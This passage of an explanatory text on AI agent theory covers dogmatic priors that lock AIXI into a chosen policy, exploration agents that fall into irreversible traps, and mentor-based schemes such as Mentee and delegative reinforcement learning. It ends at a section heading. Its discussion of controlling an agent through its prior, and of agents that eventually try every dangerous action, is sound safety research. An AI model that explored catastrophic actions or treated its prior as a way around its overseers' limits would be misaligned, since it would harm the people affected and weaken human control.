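The agent in the example above had an ordinary prior and explored for a while. Leike and Hutter show that other priors can lead to much worse behaviour. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ as long as the policy's expected value stays above an arbitrarily small threshold $\varepsilon$. They call this a *dogmatic prior*.

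The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds one environment, which we can call the obedience environment. While the agent follows the policy $\pi$, the obedience environment produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. The new prior puts weight 1/2 on the obedience environment and $\varepsilon/2$ on $\xi$. It is still universal because it includes $\xi$, which gives every computable environment positive weight.

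Suppose $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\pi$ is the policy "always pull the right lever", which has an expected payment of 0.5 per pull. The normalised weights are 0.9901 for the obedience environment and 0.0099 for the ordinary mixture.

| Next action | Value in the ordinary mixture | Value in the obedience environment | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| right lever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left lever | at most 1 | 0 | at most 0.0099 |

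The agent pulls the right lever, even if the left one would give a reward every time. Its weights then don't change, because the obedience environment and $\xi$ assigned the same probability to what happened. Bayes' rule can't change them until the agent disobeys, and it won't disobey while the value of $\pi$ is above 0.01.

*Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, includes the example of an agent that only ever outputs "I am stupid". An operator could try to change this by withholding all reward. The agent's estimate of the sentence's value would fall, and once it was below $\varepsilon$ the agent would try something else. But the commenter who proposed the example doubted that this would work for a very small $\varepsilon$, since an occasional stray reward, for instance from a cosmic ray, might keep the estimate above $\varepsilon$.

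Leike and Hutter apply the construction to several standard tasks. In an MDP, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected reward. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. They also prove that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from that policy's by less than $\varepsilon$ in every environment, computable or not.

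An agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps can even have a universal prior under which all policies are equally good. With two actions, this prior works as if a hidden coin flip before each step decided whether the actions swap effects. The flips are independent, so earlier results don't help the agent predict the next flip, and it expects the same reward whichever actions it chooses.

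These results also undermine the standard claims that AIXI is optimal. Leike's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal uses the same device as the dogmatic prior, an environment that punishes any departure from a chosen policy. The proof needs only a partially observable MDP with finitely many states, so using a smaller class of environments doesn't solve the problem.

*Balanced* Pareto optimality avoids this triviality by weighting the environments and requiring the highest average value. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average, with universal weights, as a measure of machine intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that with suitable weights "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. In one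 of their examples, 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. No policy then scores between 0.001 and 0.999, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

### Would a natural machine avoid the problem?

One could object that nobody would choose such a prior. The obedience environment has a large weight only because Leike and Hutter built a machine on which its program is short. On a "natural" machine, the program would be long and the environment's weight small.

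It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers someone who has seen a long string of zeros and has to predict the next bit. In an ordinary programming language, "all zeros" is a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones". In another language the second program is shorter, because program length depends on which operations the language treats as basic. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to settle the matter by giving machines more probability the more easily other machines can simulate them. He looked for a distribution that this process leaves unchanged, and found that none exists.

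Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a trusted reference machine, and be simulated by it, using a short extra program. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their own figures also suggest that a dogmatic machine for a simple policy $\pi$, such as "always pull right", could pass any test that tolerates a modest number of extra bits. Simulating the reference machine on the dogmatic one takes at most $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and 10 bits for $\varepsilon$ = 0.001. The number of extra bits needed to simulate the dogmatic machine on the reference machine depends mainly on the reference machine and on how complex $\pi$ is.

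Commenters in the LessWrong discussion expected that an ordinary language such as C++, with nothing strange added, would avoid the problem, but acknowledged they had no proof. Their expectation is reasonable, because in an ordinary language a program that gives zero reward forever after a deviation from $\pi$ is about as long as one that gives full reward forever after the same deviation. The two have similar weights, so their effects on the agent's choice partly cancel. But an agent that already gets 0.9 per step can lose 0.9 and gain only 0.1, so together these hypotheses make a successful agent more cautious. Orseau's theorem also applies to natural machines, so a good choice of machine might rule out absurd behaviour, but it can't make AIXI explore enough in every environment.

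Defenders of the universal prior also reply that the differences between machines disappear with enough data. Neth explains that this holds for prediction because each universal prior gives every possible sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. The priors therefore agree on what is possible, and by a standard theorem their predictions converge. (He adds that computable approximations of the prior don't always converge.) But the theorem assumes that everyone sees the same data, which is true when they are only predicting, since a prediction doesn't change the next bit. An agent's actions affect what it sees, so an agent that never pulls the left lever will never see the data that would bring it into agreement with one that does.

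One commenter suggested that operators supply the missing data by overriding the agent's controls during a learning phase and making it try many different actions, until its prior no longer mattered much. This would fix the agent that only says "I am stupid". Another commenter replied that the prior might also give a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that lots of good things happen if the sun blows up. No learning phase could test that, so the operators would already have to know which hypotheses were dangerous, which is the same problem as choosing a good prior.

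### Agents that keep exploring

An agent can also reach asymptotic optimality by exploring more than is Bayes-optimal, but simple random exploration isn't enough in general environments. Suppose an agent takes a random action at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and an important feature of the environment is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so the agent will explore at only finitely many of them. It has about a 29% chance of exploring at none of them. Cohen and colleagues note that a slower decline in exploration helps in this environment but can miss even rarer events.

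In general environments, *Thompson sampling* draws an environment from the posterior, acts on it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the example with the two actions, after a failed trial at step 100, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is 1/103, and the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it again. For a Thompson sampler with the same belief, after a while, about 1% of draws will be environments in which action 1 already gives a reward. The agent is certain to draw one eventually, and if action 1 has started to give a reward by then, the agent will find out. If it hasn't, the agent may waste a whole horizon on it, about 44 steps here. Each failure lowers the chance of another trial, so the trials become rarer and the average loss approaches zero.

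This works in general because the posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and seeing where the best policy for that environment leads. The agent also eventually draws a false hypothesis that predicts a better outcome, and the prediction fails when the agent acts on it. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in this average sense, and that its regret is sublinear if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

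*BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, is Bayes-optimal most of the time but explores in bursts. Before each decision, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon, measured by how far its beliefs would shift. If this exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward for one horizon and follows the policy that gains the most information. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount of information to learn, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

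*Inq* uses the same measure of information but decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from explorations of various lengths. Cohen and colleagues report that it is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discounting is geometric or similar. This seems to contradict Lattimore and Hutter, who concluded in 2011 that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, probably because their proof covers only deterministic agents. If an agent's exploration follows a fixed rule, there can be an environment in which the best opportunities come up only when the agent isn't exploring. An agent that explores at random has no fixed schedule around which such an environment could be built.

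The guarantees of all three agents concern the distant future, and can predict earlier behaviour poorly. In the maze experiments of Aslanides and colleagues, Thompson sampling did worse than the approximately Bayes-optimal agent. It would pick a tile where the dispenser might be, go there, and wait for a whole planning period before picking another. The planner couldn't find a route to tiles more than six steps away. The Bayes-optimal agent kept moving, because every empty tile made the unvisited ones more likely to hold the dispenser. Thompson sampling needs less computation per plan, and the performance gap shrank when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action. These agents also suffer more harm in dangerous environments, because they eventually try everything, including things that could destroy them.

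### Predicting and shaping the agent through its prior

The dogmatic prior shows that we can infer little about what a capable agent will do just from assuming that it maximises reward. Nearly any behaviour that a program can produce is Bayes-optimal, or very close to it, for some universal prior. Safety arguments often start from reward maximisation, but they need a further premise to support a claim such as "the agent will eventually discover that it can get more reward by doing X". Either the agent's prior must make X worth testing, or the agent must explore more than is Bayes-optimal, as a Thompson sampler does.

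An agent can also have a good record of predictions and still hold unsound beliefs. The dogmatic agent in the example is 99% certain of something false, yet it forecasts its own rewards as well as an agent with the ordinary mixture would. An evaluator who compares its forecasts with the results will find nothing wrong. To discover the false belief, the evaluator would have to learn what the agent expects from actions it doesn't take.

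In principle, a designer could use the dogmatic prior to control an agent by making it expect zero reward if it leaves an approved policy. The theorem guarantees obedience only while the approved policy's value is above the threshold, so the guarantee would fail if that value fell too low. The designer must also write the entire approved policy as a program, and someone who can do that could run the program instead of the agent. A designer might instead make the agent expect a penalty for a few specific actions. This requires much less knowledge, but the proof doesn't cover it. The obedience environment matches the ordinary mixture until the agent disobeys, so nothing the agent sees before then can count against it. But a belief about a few penalties could weaken if, for example, the agent saw someone else take the forbidden action without any bad result.

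Less extreme priors affect behaviour too. Aslanides and colleagues compared a Bayesian agent that considered every location for the dispenser equally likely with an agent that went through the hypotheses in a fixed order, always acting on the first one it hadn't ruled out. The order came from a convention for numbering the tiles, but it happened to put locations near the starting point first, so the second agent searched there first. In mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, the second agent did significantly better, because the first often went deep into the maze before it had finished checking nearby tiles.

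Some people in the LessWrong discussion hoped to avoid the dependence on the prior by setting a minimum rate of exploration for any agent. One commenter objected with the example of two physical theories that fit all the evidence so far. An experiment could decide between them, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, which a minimum rate of exploration doesn't take into account.

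## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose an agent has a safe option that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step forever, and a button it has never tried. Pressing the button has a 0.95 probability of giving a reward of 1 at every later step, and a 0.05 probability of giving 0 at every later step whatever the agent does. The expected reward per step after pressing is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which is more than 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent presses the button and accepts a one-in-twenty chance of receiving no reward from then on. If the safe option gave 0.97, the agent would never press the button.

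The discount factor doesn't affect the choice here, because each outcome gives the same reward at every step. A more patient agent is therefore no more careful. The choice depends on how much reward the agent already gets from the safe option. If that reward is 0.9, the agent presses whenever it thinks the chance of ruin is below 10%, and if it is 0.5, the threshold rises to 50%.

A Bayes-optimal agent measures how bad a catastrophe is only by the reward lost. A reward of 0 afterwards may describe the damage fairly if the button might wreck a cheap robot, but is probably far too mild if it might kill people. A designer could set the reward after ruin to −2, which lowers the value of pressing to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and the agent would decline. But the designer would have to foresee the catastrophe and assign it a suitable reward.

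### Why no learner can guarantee low regret

The 95% figure came from the agent's prior. Learning theorists usually want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior, such as sublinear regret in every environment of some class. If the class includes traps, such a guarantee can be impossible even when the class contains only two environments.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes *a*, but if it ever takes *b*, it falls into a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment the actions are swapped, so *b* is safe and *a* leads to the trap. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it takes *a* first with probability $q$, it falls into the trap immediately with probability $1-q$ in the original environment and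 $q$ in the swapped one. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in at least one environment the agent loses on average at least half a unit of reward per step, forever.

More data doesn't help, because a single action already shows the agent which environment it is in, and if that action was wrong, the knowledge is useless. On the two-lever slot machine, by contrast, a wrong first pull cost less than one coin.

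Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to high reward forever or low reward forever, so the learner risks a permanent loss whether it tries the action or ignores it. Most algorithms with regret guarantees try it. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes end up entering every trap they encounter.

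Discounting can also lead an agent that knows its environment perfectly to enter a trap on purpose. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and then 0 forever, and another gives 0.05 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a normalised value of 0.1 and the second 0.05. The optimal discounting agent takes the first action, and its undiscounted regret then grows by 0.05 at every step. The regret bound for Thompson sampling requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes this assumption as unavoidable.

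### How learning theory assumes traps away

The most common way to exclude traps is to assume ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that researchers present this as "a harmless technical assumption", although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and can't recover on its own after a crash. Many exploration algorithms favour rarely visited states, which is sensible only if the agent can always come back. Most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored them reasonably well.

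Cohen and colleagues explain why assuming ergodicity is more dangerous than most of the slightly false simplifying assumptions that theorists use. Those usually do little harm; an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise, for example, often does only a little worse on real noise. But an algorithm designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically in a real one, because its design assumes that catastrophic failure cannot happen.

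Another approach is to divide the agent's life into episodes. In the simplest version, the world returns to its starting state after each episode, as a video game does. Kosoy also describes a version without resets. In each episode, the theorist compares the agent with the best policy for that episode alone, given whatever happened in earlier episodes. An agent that has fallen into a trap can then have sublinear regret, because in later episodes the best policy can't escape the trap either.

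Asymptotic optimality has the same feature. Suppose that the button from the opening example is in fact the ruinous kind, and that an agent takes the safe option for nine steps and then presses the button at step 10. The best policy would have collected 0.9 at every step. How large a mistake this was depends on the method of counting:

| Comparison | Loss over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| With the best policy from the start, no resets | 891.9 units of reward |
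| With the best policy from the start, if the world resets every 100 steps and the agent never presses again | 81.9 units of reward |
| With the best policy from the agent's current position | a gap in value of 0.9 just before the press, and none after it |

It is reasonable to assume resets when an agent trains in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage. Kosoy objects to the assumption for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, where a simulation may not capture everything that matters. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after deployment, however thoroughly its developers trained it in the laboratory.

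Some researchers allow traps but give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid them, such as a list of the actions that cause a catastrophe, or one policy known to be safe. Either would solve the problem with actions *a* and *b*, but someone must already have this knowledge and be able to write it down.

### The "curiosity killed the cat" theorem

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, since even an agent that has already pressed the ruinous button counts as optimal. One might expect such a lenient requirement to be safe. Cohen and colleagues proved that it isn't, because an agent has to explore so much to satisfy it. Their theorem concerns an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It assumes that the true environment μ is computable and satisfies what they call the *No Heaven* assumption, that the agent's value doesn't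 approach the maximum of 1:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_t) < 1 \quad \text{with probability one}$$

Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event can be anything that is true or false of the agent's entire history, such as "the agent gets destroyed".

An event remains accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some type of situation that a program can detect from the history must recur infinitely often. There must also be a computable policy that, when followed for $k$ steps from any situation of that type, causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, where $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ are fixed. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

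#### The proof

Suppose the agent can pull a red lever whenever a lamp is lit, and the lamp lights infinitely often. The proof starts from the assumption that the agent pulls the lever three times and then never again.

1. Imagine an environment identical to the true one up to the fourth pull, and which gives a reward of 1 forever after that pull. A program can compute this environment, because it can compute the true one and count the pulls.
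2. The agent never makes the fourth pull. It therefore sees the same histories, with the same probabilities, in both environments, and it acts the same way in both.
3. In the imagined environment, whenever the lamp is lit, the best possible value is 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap between the two therefore returns every time the lamp lights.
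4. So the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment. This contradicts the premise that it is strongly optimal in all computable ones.

The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this by induction from single actions to sequences of any finite length. This gives their "Try Everything" lemma: in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will follow every computable policy for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

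The theorem follows from the lemma. If destruction remains accessible, some policy causes it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ from a recurring situation. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies its chance of survival by at most $1 - \varepsilon$, so that chance tends to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, it is at most 37% after a thousand attempts and 0.005% after ten thousand.

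#### What the No Heaven assumption does

The assumption is needed only in step 3. If the agent's value were already approaching 1, the imagined environment would offer almost no improvement, and the agent could stop exploring and still be optimal. A safe option with a reward of 0.97 isn't enough for this. The Bayes-optimal agent leaves the button alone, but a strongly optimal agent without access to a better option has to press it eventually, however unlikely it thinks the button is to work.

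The assumption permits a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as the agent doesn't get nearly maximal reward for almost all of its effective horizon. Operators could deliberately violate it by giving the agent nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent able to recognise this could stop exploring, but that this would effectively freeze its policy. The three agents that explore more than is Bayes-optimal (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) would not benefit, because they try everything whether or not such reward is available.

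#### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem doesn't prove that the agent will be destroyed, because destruction might become inaccessible instead. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself even if it tried would have lost much of its ability to act. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

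This interpretation is plausible, but the formal definition is a little broader. The probability $\varepsilon$ has to stay fixed, so destruction also counts as inaccessible if the agent's best chance of causing it is 1/2 at one opportunity, 1/4 at the next, then 1/8, and so on. An agent could therefore survive with its other abilities intact if its world kept getting safer. Its survival would depend on that world, since the lemma means that the agent keeps trying dangerous things for as long as they are available.

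The conclusion is weaker for weakly optimal agents. Their loss only has to vanish on average, so they can neglect opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and colleagues show that, for such an agent, every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the opportunities for it make up a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. A weakly optimal agent can therefore avoid jumping off a cliff forever if it reaches the edge only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An edge that it reaches on one step in a hundred is regularly accessible, so this exception gives little protection to a robot that passes a cliff every day.

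Neither theorem specifies how long this takes. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, the agents searched a 10 × 10 maze in which each tile had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explored until they fell into traps. The maze had many traps and the agents could not detect one before stepping on it, so the result shows how exploration goes wrong but not how soon it would in a less dangerous environment.

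### Should the agent decline to explore, or ask for help?

The theorem doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents because they aren't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues remark that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which seems reasonable to them given their result. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful. They recommend having a trusted outsider do the exploring, rather than drawing the natural conclusion that we should give up on asymptotic optimality and aim for Bayes-optimality.

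#### The case for Bayes-optimality

A Bayes-optimal agent can leave a button alone *because* it is dangerous, and can tell risky experiments from harmless ones. Someone trying an unfamiliar dish, for example, doesn't know whether they will like it but is nearly certain that it won't kill them. With sensible beliefs, a Bayes-optimal agent would try the dish but not a poison, while a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would eventually try both.

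The difficulty is that the agent needs sensible beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) observe in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can lead it into a trap if the dogma is "press the button" and the button is the trap. A prior can also make the agent too timid. If the button is safe but the agent thinks it has a 20% chance of being ruinous, it will settle for a reward of 0.9 forever when it could have had 1.

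So a recommendation to build a Bayes-optimal agent is incomplete until someone specifies the prior. But this objection shows only that a bad prior can lead the agent into a trap; it doesn't show that a reasonable one will. If the agent's beliefs are well calibrated, buttons that it considers 5% likely to be ruinous will ruin it about one time in twenty. A thousand such agents with independent buttons would collect about 950 units per step in total instead of 900, and about fifty of them would be ruined. Anyone who finds this unacceptable disagrees with the reward function, so a better prior wouldn't satisfy them.

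#### Exploring only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel suggest instead that the agent explore only states it can probably return from. They call a policy *δ-safe* if, whenever the operators recall the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ.

It is easy to get this calculation wrong by averaging the possible environments into a mean MDP. Suppose a room has a door that either always opens from the inside or never does, and the agent considers the two equally likely. In the mean MDP, each push has a 50% chance of working, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get out. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. Even if every candidate environment has a way back, the agent may not be able to return safely. If the way back is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal, an agent that doesn't know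 which environment it is in can't rely on getting back.

The restriction also has drawbacks. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The rule also forbids any step that can't be reversed, even pressing a button that the agent knows will give a reward of 1 forever. Finally, the agent must be able to learn about a state before it goes there, for instance by judging from a distance how steep a slope is. This again depends on the prior, because the agent must already believe that steep slopes are dangerous.

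#### The case for outside help

Kosoy argues that an agent can't overcome the problem of traps without prior knowledge of the environment, but that this requirement is modest because humans already have the knowledge for any task a person can do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise, so it may be easier to involve a human in the learning than to write the knowledge into a program. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

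Outside help doesn't require us to give up Bayes-optimality. Suppose that an adviser knows whether the button is safe and will tell the agent. The agent then presses only if the button is good and otherwise keeps the safe option:

| Safe option pays | Value without advice | Value with advice | Chance of ruin without advice | Chance of ruin with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 5% | 0 |
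| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.9985 | 0 | 0 |

The advice protects the bold agent from ruin and lets the cautious one collect reward it would have missed. A Bayes-optimal agent that trusts the adviser will choose to ask, provided that the reward lost by asking is smaller than the difference in value. So the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. They differ on whether the agent can rely on its own prior when no advice is available. The prior is not enough for a *guarantee*, as the example with *a* and *b* shows for every unaided learner, and Ebtekar and Cohen draw the same conclusion for general environments. An unaided agent with a good prior might still do well in our world, but nobody has proved that it would.

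Asking for help isn't enough either. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances to get the overall chance of avoiding one. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk per round leaves less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero, but only when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. The agent must be able to infer, from a limited number of answers, what the mentor would do in situations where it didn't ask.

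## Learning safely by asking a mentor for help

An agent that must choose between actions *a* and *b*, one of which leads to a trap, can't safely find out which one by trying them. But it can let a mentor choose first. If the agent knows that the mentor never enters traps and sees the mentor take *a*, it can conclude that *a* is safe and take it from then on. In Bayesian terms, the hypothesis that *a* leads to the trap assigned zero probability to the mentor choosing *a*, so Bayes' rule eliminates it. The agent learns this before it sees any reward.

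This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns agents that can learn only from the consequences of their own actions. The mentor already has the missing knowledge, but asking takes up the mentor's time. An agent that always defers is as safe as its mentor, but useless. Theorists therefore look for a rule for when to ask that lets the agent ask less and less often and still do well. Three constructions achieve this, and they differ mainly in what the agent concludes from the mentor's choices.

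### Mentee: asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for the same general setting as AIXI, where the environment can be anything with computable probabilities. On most steps, Mentee follows the policy with the highest value in its mixture. On the others, it lets the mentor pick the action.

Mentee has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about the mentor's policy. From these it calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor acted for the next $m$ steps, measured by how far its beliefs would shift. Its probability of deferring after history $h_t$ is

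$$\beta(h_t) = \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \dots + q_{m,m-1}}{m^2(m+1)}, \qquad q_{m,k} = \min\left(1, \, \frac{\eta \, G_{m,k}}{m}\right)$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the information that the agent, $k$ steps ago, expected to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. The sum leaves out any term that would reach back before the agent's first step, and the denominators keep the total at or below 1. The terms with $k > 0$ give the agent a chance to finish a lesson. If ten steps of mentoring looked informative four steps ago, they still raise the probability of deferring now.

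Cohen and colleagues prove two limit theorems. They assume that the effective horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting, that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses, and that both priors have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount to learn. Then, with probability one,

$$\beta(h_t) \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \liminf_{t \to \infty} \left[ V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_t) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_t) \right] \ge 0$$

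Mentee eventually almost never defers, and its value is eventually at least the mentor's.

If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level, the agent would keep expecting to gain at least a fixed amount of information by deferring, and would have at least a fixed chance of doing so. Over an infinite life it would gain infinite information, which contradicts the finite entropy. So the probability of deferring goes to zero, and as it does, the agent's predictions of what would happen if the mentor took over become accurate. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, as any Bayesian agent's do in the long run. Since it chooses the policy it predicts will do best, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

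#### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the 10 × 10 maze with traps in which Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had failed. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave 1 point with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee didn't know the mentor's policy. It considered every policy in which the mentor chose evenly among some non-empty subset of the four directions on each tile, which gives 15 possibilities per tile and 15¹⁰⁰ policies for the maze. With $\eta$ = 0.1, Mentee was set to explore whenever there were at least 10 bits of information to gain.

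Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three other agents and more than its mentor, and it deferred on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Mentee could beat the mentor because the mentor walks at random and wanders away from dispensers, while Mentee can go back to them.

The result depends on the prior as well as the mentor. Mentee began by considering each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The one-in-four chance of losing 30 points per step forever already made the agent avoid unfamiliar tiles when it acted alone. The mentor did the exploring that this caution would have prevented. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a more optimistic prior.

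#### What Mentee doesn't guarantee

The second theorem compares what Mentee earns with what the mentor would earn by taking over *now*, so it can hold for an agent that is already in a trap, as asymptotic optimality can. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, although the exploration is safe, the agent may still destroy itself on a step when it acts alone.

This risk can be large. Suppose Mentee must choose between *a* and *b*, each environment is equally likely, and Mentee has nothing to learn about the mentor's habits. One step would reveal which environment Mentee is in, so the expected information gain is one bit. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the formula implies that Mentee defers on the first step with a probability of about 5.6%. Otherwise it picks for itself, so averaged over the two environments it ends up in the trap about 47% of the time.

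A larger $\eta$ would help here, but a deeper problem is that Mentee's beliefs about the environment and about the mentor are independent, so Mentee learns nothing from the mentor's choices about what is dangerous. In the earlier example, the agent thinks the untried button is 95% likely to be good, and it also has a safe option with a reward of 0.9. A mentor who knows that the button is ruinous will never press it. After watching the mentor leave it alone a thousand times, Mentee will still be 95% sure that the button is good, and will press it when it next acts alone.

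### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy connects the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a pair, consisting of a way the environment might work and the policy that the mentor would follow in it. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and a known reward for each state, and there are $N$ hypotheses, which start with equal weights. In each hypothesis the mentor has to be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state

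- the mentor never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and
- the mentor takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) had already described such a mentor as "merely sane". The mentor must be cautious but needs very little skill. For example, on a slot machine where every lever is safe, a mentor who pulls levers at random qualifies if ε is small enough.

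The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling:

1. The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and adopts the best policy for it for the next $T$ steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in this state. If so, it takes the action. If not, it delegates the step to the mentor.
3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on what the mentor did.
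4. It deletes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check, or delegates, until the $T$ steps are up.

The check works because a sane mentor never does anything ruinous. If the mentor might take an action under every hypothesis, then the action is safe under every hypothesis, even if the agent has never seen the mentor take it in that state.

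Suppose that a button is equally likely to be good or ruinous. The mentor presses a good button on 2% of opportunities and never presses a ruinous one. When the agent draws the "good" hypothesis, it wants to press the button, but the mentor would never do so if the button were ruinous, so the agent delegates. If the mentor presses the button, the agent learns that it is good. Each time the mentor declines, "good" becomes slightly less probable. With η = 0.01, the agent discards "good" after 228 refusals and takes the safe option from then on. It never presses a ruinous button. If the button is good, the agent needs about 50 delegations on average and has a 1% chance of giving up too early.

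#### The regret bound

Kosoy proves that, once γ is close enough to 1, the regret in each of the $N$ environments is at most

$$C \left[ N^6 \ln N \left( \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A| \right) (\bar{t} + 1) \right]^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly a mistake can be when it isn't fatal. The regret is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and it compares the agent with the best policy *from the start*, so falling into a trap counts in full. The effective horizon is roughly proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound.

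The agent delegates only a few times, for much the same reason as in Mentee's case. It delegates because plausible hypotheses disagree about the mentor, so each time it learns at least some minimum amount by watching the mentor, and it can learn at most $\ln N$ in total.

If the agent never deleted unlikely hypotheses, one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate for a very long time. But it might delete the true hypothesis, and then the check no longer protects it. The chance of this is provably at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. Both η and $T$ have to be set in advance for a particular discount factor, so an agent tuned for one horizon has no guarantee for a much longer one.

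### Carrying advice over to similar states

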